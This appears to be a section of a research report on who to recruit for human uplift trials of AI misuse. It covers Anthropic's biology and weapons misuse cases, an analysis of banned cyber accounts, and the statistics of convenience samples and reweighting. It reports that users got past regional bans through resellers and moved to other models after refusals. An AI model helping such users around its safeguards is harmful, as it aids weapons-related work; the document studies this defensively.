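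A profile of misusers drawn from these cases would rest on only a handful of people. It would describe a lone insider or a close-knit sect with some scientific or medical training and access to a workplace laboratory or a group's money. The people in these cases are not a fair sample even of past attackers, because historians know most about those who succeeded or whom the police caught. Someone with no training who tried to grow a pathogen in a garage, failed and gave up would probably not appear in the record. Novice trials are about that kind of person, because the worry is that a chatbot would have turned the failure into a success.

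The record also predates useful chatbots. In a 2025 article, Anthropic notes that terrorist groups quickly adopted encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, and expects them to do the same with AI. If that is right, future attackers could have less training than past ones.

### Working scientists with uncertain aims

Developers can see some misuse of their own models as it happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biology cases, which Anthropic believes are the first such cases a private company has made public.

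None of the five involves a novice. Anthropic describes the people concerned as working scientists, and in each case they or their suppliers got around its ban on use from certain countries:

- A platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, sought Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and a military institute was to carry it out.
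- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of an account reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. It took about an hour.
- A researcher compiled an atlas of venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
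- A researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. All the research could serve medicine or public health. The company banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional restrictions. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reported that the scientists were using the models "to create potential biological weapons", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. The same article quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation".

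This uncertainty about intent makes the target population hard to define. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a capable one would hide it behind a plausible research purpose. Some users may not even know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, the people using the model would be different from those who intend harm. A human uplift trial that selected participants for their level of malice would then be matching them to the wrong people, and ordinary professional scientists could be quite good proxies for the actual users.

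How much the model helped these scientists is also unclear. Anthropic judged that the model gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest class of models. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives an operation. Investigators estimate this from the logs, with no control arm to show what the same person would have done without AI.

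Five cases can't show that most biological misusers are scientists. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they "aren't typical misuse". One of its searches covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search will find state-funded researchers but miss lone amateurs. An amateur who openly asked for a weapon would also probably be refused, and the attempt would be unlikely to become a case study.

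The same report covers conventional weapons, where the purpose was usually clearer. In the four cases of weapons development, the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and they used Claude for software. A cell in northern Yemen working on guided rockets and missiles used Claude in place of human software engineers. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Such users are experts in one part of a job and may be close to beginners in another, so neither a sample of undergraduates nor a sample of specialists in every step would represent them well.

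### What 832 banned accounts show

Computer crime provides hundreds of cases, though with less detail on each than the few well-documented cases in biology. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of bans because the records were detailed enough to classify each user's actions under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

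They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's bad intent was, how technically skilled the user seemed, any outside intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user worked through a chat window or through tools that can act automatically.
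- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the product zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. In their example, an inexperienced user plays with a coding tool and accidentally produces working attack code that can spread by itself. Because the user had no intent to attack, a multiplied score would be zero. With invented scores of 3 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 17 for impact, the added score would be 50, slightly above the real average of 46.8. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to look at first. But a user with a high score may not have wanted to attack anyone, and the researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

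Their most relevant finding for human uplift trials is that users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues removed that grade from the total, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between the grade and the remaining score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A straight-line relationship with skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Skilled users were somewhat more worrying on average, but many unskilled users scored high and many skilled users scored low.

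The researchers learned more from what users did with the model. The clearest mark of a high-risk user in the data was using the model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points.

Guru and colleagues' score doesn't really support their conclusion that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model gives an attacker. The score measures how concerning the activity was, and nobody knows what these users would have achieved without Claude. Of two attackers who both scored 70, a skilled one might have done nearly as much damage alone and an unskilled one might have done none. The skill grades are also a problem because Claude based them only on the conversations, where someone who hands the whole job to a model may show little of their own ability. Random errors in the grades would pull the correlation towards zero.

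Banned accounts are also a selected sample, like trial volunteers. To appear in the data, a person had to use Claude instead of a competitor's model or one running on their own computer. Anthropic then had to notice the activity, decide to ban the account, and have enough detail to classify what the person did. Careful attackers are more likely to be left out at each step. Some users in the September report turned to other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic saw only part of what they did.

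Selection of this kind can hide a relationship as well as shrink a sample. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, and the monitoring system catches most unskilled users who do something dangerous but misses most who do something minor. Skilled users hide well, so it catches only a quarter of them whatever they do.

| Invented example | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| All misusers | 200 | 800 |
| Doing dangerous work | 120 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
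| Chance of a ban for dangerous work | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of a ban for minor work | 25% | 12.5% |
| Banned accounts | 50 | 200 |
| Banned accounts doing dangerous work | 30 (60%) | 120 (60%) |

Skilled people are three times as likely to be doing dangerous work among all misusers, but no more likely among the banned accounts, so an analyst who saw only the banned accounts would conclude that skill is irrelevant. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's data are distorted in this way, and a different pattern of detection could exaggerate the role of skill instead. The 0.28 describes the accounts that Anthropic caught and documented, and the figure for attackers in general may be very different.

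The same caution applies to trends. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers really were doing riskier things, but say better detection may have contributed to the rise. Also, an account doesn't always represent one person. The reseller's account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a small team of Russian freelancers working on drones had nine accounts.

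Even so, the banned accounts include attackers at every level of apparent skill, some of them with high scores, so a hacking trial that recruited only professionals or only beginners would leave out people whom Anthropic has caught.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whom to study because there is so little evidence about who misusers are. The disagreement is strongest in biology, where trials with experts need different tasks, budgets and recruiters from trials with novices.

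The case for novices starts from their numbers. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if given the means, and apply that rate to the United States:

- Whole population: 300,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 300 willing attackers.
- People with a biology PhD: 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2 willing attackers.

The number that matters for a model's release is how many extra attacks succeed because of it, which is the number of willing attackers multiplied by the rise in each one's chance of success. If the assumptions hold, a model that took every willing expert from certain failure to certain success would add 0.2 successful attacks. It would add just as many if it raised each willing novice's chance of success by one in 1,500, or about 0.07 percentage points, an effect too small for any trial so far to detect.

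The assumptions are shaky, however. The figure of 300 million includes infants, hospital patients and millions of people who would make little progress with any chatbot, whereas the novices in the developers' frameworks have some technical background. If 30 million people had such a background, the number of willing novices would fall to 30, and their chance of success would have to rise by 0.67 points to match the experts. That still favours studying novices, but by a factor of 150 instead of 1,500.

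A larger problem is the assumption that malice is equally common among experts and everyone else. No survey exists to check this. Malice may be rarer among experts, because their profession mostly attracts people who want to cure diseases, and those who work with the most dangerous agents often go through background checks. But an expert can act on a grievance that would remain a fantasy for someone else, and a person who already wants to cause an epidemic may study biology for that reason.

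Small differences in how common malice is among novices and experts can change which group poses the larger danger. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and an expert's by 10. If one person in a million is a willing attacker in both groups, the 300 willing novices add 0.03 successful attacks and the experts add 0.02. If malice were twice as common among experts, they would add 0.04 and become the larger danger. But if the model raised a novice's chance by 0.1 points, malice would have to be 15 times as common among experts as among novices for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle which group is more dangerous, but it does show that the answer depends on how common malice is in each group and how much the model helps each one.

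Those who favour studying experts cite Aum's scientists, who had graduate training, and the anthrax letters, which probably came from a senior researcher. These cases are good evidence that some experts are dangerous, but weaker evidence of how common malice is among experts. If one in a million biology PhDs were willing to attack, there would be an 18% chance of at least one willing attacker among 200,000 of them at any given time, and a higher chance over several decades as new people join the profession. A single American case would therefore not be very surprising even if malice were that rare.

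Successful attackers are also a poor guide to who was willing to attack. Before chatbots, almost anyone would have needed training to carry out a biological attack successfully, so most successful attackers would have been trained even if untrained people were just as likely to want to attack. The ricin letters suggest that untrained people do try. If AI makes training less necessary, the mix of successful attackers would change.

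Another weakness of the head-count is that it treats each expert as an independent individual with a one-in-a-million chance of malice, so it misses anyone whom a group persuades, pays or deceives. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, was not a scientist, and the sect recruited the expertise it needed. Biopreparat recruited thousands of people. The harm also depends on how severe the attacks are, as well as how many there are. Experts might attempt something far worse than a novice could, which is why the frameworks have separate thresholds for new weapons.

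The other argument for testing experts is that they are better placed to use a model's answers, so they should benefit first as models become more capable. By the time a trial shows that novices benefit, experts may have been benefiting for a year or more. On this view, expert trials give an early warning even if novices turn out to be the larger danger.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from the model than students did. In the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained more on the easiest full attack. Chance could explain either result. Experts can gain less from a model on tasks they already know how to do, in which case its effects would appear first among people with less training.

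Anthropic's judgements came in the opposite order to the one this argument predicts. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific background to make known weapons. It was still confident that the model fell well short of giving sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, and it lost that confidence only with later models. The two judgements concern different tasks, though, and any claim about who benefits first has to specify the task. Experts may well be the first to benefit on any one task, while novices are the first to benefit overall because the task they need help with is easier.

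A trial meant to give early warning and a trial meant to estimate total harm could therefore reasonably recruit different people. Both sides of the dispute also tend to overlook people between beginner and expert, such as laboratory technicians, nurses, recent biology graduates and engineers from a neighbouring field. They far outnumber people with a biology PhD, and they can already do some of the work that a beginner can't. The nurse in Oregon was one of them, and so, arguably, were Aum's scientists, who had advanced degrees but had never made the weapons they were trying to make.

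## What research on user studies shows about convenience samples

Nobody can check a trial's volunteers against real attackers. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology, can make a similar check because they mostly want to know about programmers or the general public, whom they can find and test. Several teams have given the same task or questionnaire to a convenience sample and to the people it stood in for, then compared the results.

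These comparisons suggest that convenience samples often give inaccurate estimates of how well people perform or how much they know, but more often correctly show whether a change in conditions helps. Uplift is the effect of such a change, so this is fairly encouraging for misuse trials. However, the best evidence comes from tasks far shorter and easier than an attack.

### Why one study cannot do everything

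The social psychologist Joseph McGrath argued that researchers want three things from a study of human behaviour: results that hold for many kinds of people, precise control and measurement of what they do, and a realistic setting. No single study can maximise all three. *Methodology Matters* (2021), which examines research methods in software engineering, summarises McGrath's view of methods as "bounded opportunities", meaning that each method makes some findings possible and prevents others.

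The goals of studying a wide range of people, keeping the setting realistic and controlling the conditions often conflict. A questionnaire can reach thousands of people across a country, but it records only what they say they do. Watching programmers at their own desks is realistic, but the researcher can't hold their deadlines or colleagues constant. To study a wider range of people, Hong and colleagues would have had to open laboratories outside Boston, with other instructors and equipment, and the added variation would have made any effect of AI harder to detect.

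This trade-off is a rule of thumb, since a bad study can be weak in all three respects and a larger budget can sometimes improve two at once. It especially affects uplift trials because they have few participants and tight budgets. For example, Paskov and colleagues note that longer trials in ordinary surroundings are closer to real use of AI, but also give participants more chances to share tips between arms or use a forbidden chatbot.

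McGrath and Philip Runkel recommended triangulation, which means combining methods with different weaknesses. To study misuse, an evaluator might combine a laboratory trial with undergraduates, a planning trial with biologists, and the records of banned accounts. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than a larger version of any one of them.

### Small, local and educated samples

Researchers who study computer users have generally accepted samples that limit how well their findings generalize to other people. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined all 465 papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the field's leading conference. Of these, 423 included a study with participants. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants. With outliers excluded, in-person studies averaged 18 participants and remote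 studies averaged 197. Among the studies that stated whether participants were students, about a fifth used only students.

*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from the acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers found 2,768 papers with human participants in the 2016 to 2020 CHI proceedings, but could establish the participants' country for only 1,076. In those papers, 73% of the samples came from Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population. More than half of the world's countries supplied no participants. The non-Western share rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020.

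Education was just as skewed. In the quarter of papers that gave enough detail, about 70% of participants were at university or had finished a degree. Convenience explains much of this, since in 81% of the papers with a known country, the researchers recruited in a country where at least one of them worked. The Boston laboratory trial recruited through local notices, and 81% of its participants were undergraduates, so its sample was similar to those in CHI studies.

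Convenience samples are less of a problem than they look if the aim is to find faults in a design, because a dozen people are usually enough to reveal the obvious ones. If a confusing button trips up 30% of users, the chance that it trips up at least one of five test users is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and with 12 users it is almost 99%. One such case is enough to prove that the fault exists. Small samples do miss rarer faults, and a fault that affects 5% of users will escape a test with 12 people more often than not. Even a large sample of students with good eyesight won't reveal that the text is too small for older users.

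Estimating an effect is much harder. If 6 of 12 people complete a task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 21% to 79%, and a comparison between two such groups is even less precise. Caine considered a typical in-person experiment, in which 17 people each try two designs, and put its statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) at 0.49 for an effect of half a standard deviation. Caine calls this effect large, but statisticians usually call it medium. For a conventionally large effect, the power would be nearer 0.87. An experiment of this size will often miss effects that matter.

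A misuse trial can test whether a task is possible with a model's help or measure how much uplift the model provides. If one beginner completes a dangerous task with a model's help, that shows it is possible, much as one user's mistake shows that a button is confusing. It does not show uplift, because the same person might have managed with a search engine. The ten-person Los Alamos pilot was informative about what is possible, since several people without laboratory experience made the bacteria produce proinsulin, but it was far less informative about uplift.

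### One password task, three kinds of programmer

The most direct test of whether a convenience sample can stand in for the target population comes from a series of studies on how programmers store passwords. A careful programmer saves only a scrambled version of the password that a thief can't easily turn back into the original, but many websites fail to do this.

In 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program the registration page for a university social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the rest. None of the 20 in the second group stored passwords securely. Of the 20 who received the instruction, 12 achieved at least some security.

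Students might be bad stand-ins for working programmers. They also knew that they were in a study and that no real passwords were at risk. Of the 28 who did not store passwords securely, 15 said they would have if they had been working for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired programmers through Freelancer.com to finish its registration page. Their pilot had used a university social network, which one freelancer guessed was a student exercise, so they invented a photo-sharing company for sports fans and gave it a website. They told the freelancers the truth after the job was done. Only one of the 43 had suspected a study, and the researchers excluded that person from the statistical analysis.

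The freelancers did not do noticeably better than the students, even though they believed real customers would use their code. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports 17 secure solutions and 25 insecure ones. As with the students, an explicit instruction to store passwords securely made a statistically significant difference. Both groups copied code from the internet and used outdated methods. Some freelancers used Base64, an encoding that disguises a password but does not protect it.

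The raw totals for the two groups are not strictly comparable. Half of the students had a programming framework with built-in support for password storage, which the freelancers lacked, but any freelancer who submitted code that stored passwords in plain text was asked to fix it. The field study also had less control than the laboratory, as McGrath would have predicted. The first 17 freelancers received code that already contained two security components. This was an accidental hint, though none of those who had not been told about security acted on it.

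The team later gave a password-storage task to 36 developers employed by companies. They wrote significantly more secure code than the students, and chose better settings than the students or the freelancers. But the instruction and the choice of framework had significant effects in all the samples.

A study of students alone would therefore have underestimated how securely company developers store passwords, but it would have correctly found that telling programmers to think about security helps. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the field for using student samples in trials of skilled work, because the task required real programming and the researchers tested whether students could stand in for professionals instead of assuming it.

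A significant effect in each group shows only that the instruction helped every group, not that it helped them equally. A decision about misuse also requires absolute success rates, which can't be worked out from a risk ratio without the control arm's success rate.

### Online panels and the American public

Convenience samples increasingly come from websites where people do small tasks for pay. The best known is Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?* (2019), Redmiles, Kross and colleagues asked three groups of Americans the same 26 questions about online security and privacy. The first group was 3,000 people reached by random telephone dialling and weighted to match the population. The second was 480 MTurk workers. The third was a panel of 428 people whom a survey company had selected to resemble the census in age, race, gender and income.

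The panel differed more from the telephone sample than MTurk did, although it should have been closer. MTurk workers differed significantly from the public on about half of the questions, and the panel on about four-fifths. In both the telephone and MTurk samples, 7.5% of people had lost money to an online scam, compared with 15% in the panel. But MTurk workers were more likely than the public to look for security advice on websites (58% compared with 21%).

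Redmiles and colleagues gave extra weight to groups underrepresented on MTurk, such as older and less educated people, but the results hardly improved. They suspect the remaining differences come from internet skill, which a census does not measure. If so, a sample can match a population on every demographic trait and still differ from it on a trait that affects the results.

Five years after those MTurk responses were collected, the reassuring part of this result no longer held. For *Replication*, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) surveyed 800 people on MTurk and two groups of 800 on Prolific, a rival site built for researchers. One Prolific group matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and the other was simply half men and half women. They compared the responses with those of 4,272 people surveyed by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that recruits its panel at random.

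For each question, they calculated the total variation distance between two sets of answers. This is roughly the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two sets to match. On one factual question, 62.6% of the Pew sample answered correctly, 9.3% incorrectly and 28.2% were unsure. In the gender-balanced Prolific group, the figures were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%. The distance is half the sum of the gaps:

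½ × (24.0 + 6.5 + 17.6) ≈ 24%

The table gives the average distance from the Pew answers for each type of question.

| Type of question | MTurk | Prolific, matched to population | Prolific, gender-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, mainly social media use | 41% | 22% | 27% |
| Experiences | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| Knowledge | 30% | 23% | 24% |
| Perceptions | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Beliefs about what should be true | 15% | 7% | 8% |
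| All 30 questions | 29% | 13% | 14% |

MTurk answers differed significantly from Pew's on 29 of the 30 questions. Response quality had fallen sharply, with 39% of MTurk participants failing a check that asked them to define "digital privacy" in their own words, compared with under 1% on Prolific. Even after Tang and colleagues removed those who failed, kept only people who were under 50 or had been to college, and reweighted the rest, the average distance from Pew's answers was still 17%.

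Prolific users represented the public well on questions about opinions and experiences but poorly on questions about knowledge, because they knew more than the public. Matching the sample on demographics raised the cost of the survey from $1,600 to $2,784 but brought its answers only one percentage point closer to Pew's on average. This "representative" sample had the right mix of ages and ethnicities, but 53% of its members had a degree, compared with 30% of the weighted Pew sample.

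Knowledge is the category most relevant to a misuse trial. An evaluator who recruits "novices" on Prolific for a hacking trial will probably get people who know more about computer security than most adults, even if their ages and ethnicities match the census. Asking participants about relevant knowledge before the trial would be a better use of money than demographic matching.

### When the sample hardly matters

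Those surveys all measured levels, such as how many people know a fact or have lost money to a scam. Experiments measure effects, and convenience samples have a better record at estimating those. Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix, in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates across Samples* (2018), examined 27 survey experiments run on both a national sample and a convenience sample. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary the text or question people read and compare their answers. Earlier work had found that average effects in the two kinds of sample tended to agree.

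Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix wanted to know why. Perhaps the texts affected nearly everyone to a similar degree, in which case the choice of participants would hardly matter. Or perhaps the effects varied a lot, but in ways unrelated to who joins a convenience sample. They used more than 100,000 responses to compare effects within subgroups, such as people of different ages, education levels and political parties. Mostly, the effects were similar across groups.

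This argument is a much better defence of convenience samples than the usual one, that the budget was small, but it holds only where effects vary little between people (the next section gives the exact condition). Survey experiments seem especially likely to meet this condition because everyone receives the same few sentences and the outcome is an opinion, so nobody fails for lack of skill. Hardly anyone gives up halfway, either.

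Effects vary more in some other simple experiments. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, review research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. After correction for journals' tendency to publish successes, the average effect is close to zero, but 95% of effects should fall between −0.92 and 1.08 standard deviations. They compare this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average, but could add 108 or take away 92.

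Much of that spread comes from differences between the nudges and the places where people tried them, so it is weak evidence about the effect of participants alone. A better comparison is an experiment on defaults, in which one option is already selected. Researchers ran it with 11 pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten of them, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. Some of that range will be due to chance. Still, a researcher with only one pool would have been right that defaults work but could have badly misjudged the size of the effect. Szaszi and colleagues add that even experts find it hard to predict where a nudge will succeed.

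### Whether long, skilled tasks are different

An attack has many steps, and the attacker can fail at any of them. Uplift can therefore vary greatly between people, even if a model helps everyone equally at each step.

In a hypothetical five-step task, failing any step ends the attempt, and access to a model raises everyone's chance of passing each step by ten percentage points. A person's chance of finishing is their chance of passing one step, raised to the fifth power.

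| Invented example | Passes each step without AI | Passes each step with AI | Finishes without AI | Finishes with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20% | 30% | 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.2 points | 7.6 |
| Intermediate | 50% | 60% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4.7 points | 2.5 |
| Skilled | 80% | 90% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 26.3 points | 1.8 |

The skilled person gains over a hundred times as many percentage points as the beginner, but the beginner gains most by the risk ratio. A trial with skilled volunteers would therefore greatly overstate the uplift for beginners in percentage points and understate it as a risk ratio. A bigger sample of skilled volunteers would not correct either error.

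In real tasks, people retry failed steps, and one very hard step can matter more than all the others. But the Boston trial followed the general pattern, with far more people succeeding at cell culture than completing all three core tasks. When few people finish, small differences in skill between samples can greatly change the success rate.

A model is also a less uniform treatment than a paragraph in a survey, because what people get from it depends on how they use it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

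The few misuse trials that compared skill levels gave conflicting and inconclusive results. Given the arithmetic above, we should not assume that the agreement found in survey experiments extends to building a virus or breaking into a network.

The password studies are a partial counterexample, because an effect carried over from students to professionals on a skilled task. But the treatment was a one-line instruction that everyone could understand, and the task covered only one component of a website. The studies support using students to learn whether help with one part of a task is useful, but they provide much less evidence about how often a person will complete the whole task.

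This is a good reason to report results for each step. In the invented example, the three people have very different overall uplifts but the same uplift at every step, so the step results would apply to other samples but the overall result would not. Several researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also favoured measuring sub-tasks, because this can yield useful information from a complex task even when hardly anyone finishes it.

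### Volunteers who will not work without AI

People also choose whether to join a study, and most of those invited don't. According to Security Boulevard's *Programmers who don't understand security are poor at security* (2019), the password researchers approached 260 freelancers to get their 43. Redmiles and colleagues cite evidence that more than nine in ten invited members of survey panels don't respond. This matters in a trial of AI because the people who decline would probably have gained more or less from the AI than those who accept. An important reason to decline is that they might have to work without it.

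METR ran into this problem with programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they could not. METR ran a follow-up later that year, again choosing at random which tasks developers could use AI for. This time, some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without it. METR reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made developers choosier. METR concluded that its new data probably understated how much AI was speeding developers up, and began redesigning the experiment.

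A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if enthusiasts refuse to take part. Suppose AI saves 40% of working time for 40 enthusiasts and 10% for 60 other developers, an average of 22%. If half of the enthusiasts refuse, the average among the remaining developers falls to 17.5%. Holding back tasks lowers the estimate further, because the missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most. Random assignment can't correct this, since it only divides up the people and tasks that enter the trial.

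The bias may be more serious for misuse, because the target population is people who choose to use AI. Someone who turns to a chatbot for everything is more likely than average to be in that population, and also more likely to refuse a 50% chance of spending eight weeks in a laboratory without one. Selection could also run the other way, if people volunteer hoping for free access to a powerful model and then lose interest when they are assigned to the control arm. There was no sign of that in Boston, where 64 people in each arm met the attendance rule.

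Some participants in the control arm may use a chatbot anyway. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug. If a share c of the control arm uses the model and benefits as much as the treatment arm, the measured uplift shrinks to (1 − c) times its true value. The few who admitted doing so in Boston were too few to change the result much, but if a fifth of an online control arm did the same, a true uplift of 10 points would be measured as 8.

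The risk of cheating depends very much on where the participants are. In a laboratory, researchers can block websites and hand out restricted laptops. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested teaching the two arms at different times and offering an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Hardly any of these measures work when participants are at home and can use a second screen. The old safeguards for online samples have also become weaker. Asking people to define "digital privacy" caught 39% of MTurk participants in 2022, but a chatbot can now quickly write an acceptable definition. Nobody in the same survey failed the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

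## How an effect is carried from a sample to another population

Survey experiments on convenience samples produced sound results because the effects they measured hardly varied from person to person. Simple algebra shows exactly when one group's average uplift holds for another group, and how large the error is when it doesn't.

### The average as a weighted sum

Sort people into types, such as those with and without laboratory training, and write t(x) for the average uplift among people of type x. If type x makes up a share q(x) of the target population, then:

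target average = the sum, over all types, of t(x) × q(x)

The trial's average is the same sum with the sample's shares, s(x), in place of q(x). Subtracting the target average from the trial's average gives the error from using the trial's result for the target population:

error = the sum, over all types, of t(x) × [s(x) − q(x)]

In a hypothetical trial, a chatbot raises untrained people's chance of finishing a task by 2 percentage points and trained people's by 12. Untrained people make up 80% of the volunteers but 30% of the target population.

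- Sample: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points.
- Target: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points.
- Error: 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 12 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −5 points.

The uplift measured in the trial is less than half the uplift in the target population. If both types had gained 7 points, the error would have been 7 × 0.5 − 7 × 0.5 = 0. The differences between each type's share of the sample and its share of the target population always add up to zero, so an uplift that is the same for everyone causes no error, however unrepresentative the sample is.

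When the volunteers come from the target population itself, the error has another form. Let p(x) be the probability that a person of type x takes part. The share of type x in the sample is then q(x) × p(x) ÷ (mean of p), and putting this into the formula for the error gives:

error = (mean of t × p) ÷ (mean of p) − (mean of t) = Cov(t, p) ÷ (mean of p)

Cov(t, p) is the covariance of uplift and participation. It is positive if people who gain more are also more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if uplift and participation have no linear relationship. The invented sample would arise if 28% of untrained people and 3% of trained people agreed to take part. The mean of p would then be 10.5%, and the covariance would be 0.42 − 9 × 0.105 = −0.525. Dividing the covariance by the mean of p again gives −0.525 ÷ 0.105 = −5 points.

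A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the spread of each quantity. Because the example has only two types, its correlation is −1, which is as strong as a correlation can be. If willingness to take part had depended mostly on things unrelated to uplift, the correlation might have been −0.1, and the same spreads would have produced an error of only half a point.

A sample that differs from the target population is misleading only if the difference changes the uplift. The Boston volunteers all lived within reach of one laboratory, which probably doesn't affect how much a chatbot helps with cell culture. But most of them were also students, and people used to learning from written explanations may well get more out of a chatbot.

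Whether a trait moderates an effect can depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the chatbot raised untrained people's success rate from 2% to 4% and trained people's from 12% to 24%. The gains are 2 and 12 points, so training moderates the difference. But the chatbot doubled both rates, so the risk ratio is 2 in any mixture of the two groups, including the sample and the target population.

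### Reweighting a sample

If researchers know how the sample and the target population differ, they can correct the average by weighting each participant. The weight is the share of that participant's type in the target population divided by its share in the sample. In the example, each untrained volunteer gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and each trained volunteer gets a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is 9 points, which is the correct average for the target population.

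Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then depends mostly on a few people. If the trial had 200 volunteers, only 40 were trained, 20 in each arm. A standard formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 200² ÷ (160 × 0.375² + 40 × 3.5²) ≈ 78. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 78 people recruited in the right proportions.

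Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, used a trial of cash grants to poor young adults in northern Uganda, all of whom had applied for a grant. Huang reweighted the participants to match a household survey of the region on traits such as age, gender and education. The estimated gain in vocational training fell from 337 hours to 207. The estimated gain in earnings fell from 14,000 Ugandan shillings to 7,220 and its standard error almost doubled, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

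Reweighting can also change very little. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) reweighted a trial of ten-minute doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The participants were Miami voters who had answered a series of surveys, and the target population was all adults in Florida. The estimates stayed close to the originals but became less precise. Egami and Hartman also describe a method that predicts each person's outcome from their traits, and another that combines prediction with weighting. The second gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right, provided the researchers measured the traits that matter.

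Carrying an effect from a sample to another population assumes that, within each type of person, the volunteers gain as much on average as members of the target population, whom nobody observed. For example, film graduates who sign up for eight weeks of laboratory work must represent film graduates who would never consider it. If the volunteers are more patient, and patience changes the uplift, matching on degree subject won't remove the error.

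Researchers also need to know the make-up of the target population. Surveys provide this for Florida, but there is no census of misusers. A trial can still be useful if it reports the uplift for each type of participant. If every misuser is either trained or untrained, and volunteers of each type are good proxies for misusers of that type, the average uplift for misusers must lie between 2 and 12 points, whatever the mixture. Readers can then estimate that average from their own guess about the mixture, which they cannot do if the trial reports only its overall average of 4.

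### Why malicious intent breaks the method

Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that every type of person in the target population must occur in the sample. A type's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, so the weight is undefined for a type that is missing from the sample. Malicious intent creates this problem in misuse trials, because everyone in the target population has it and, as far as anyone knows, none of the volunteers do.

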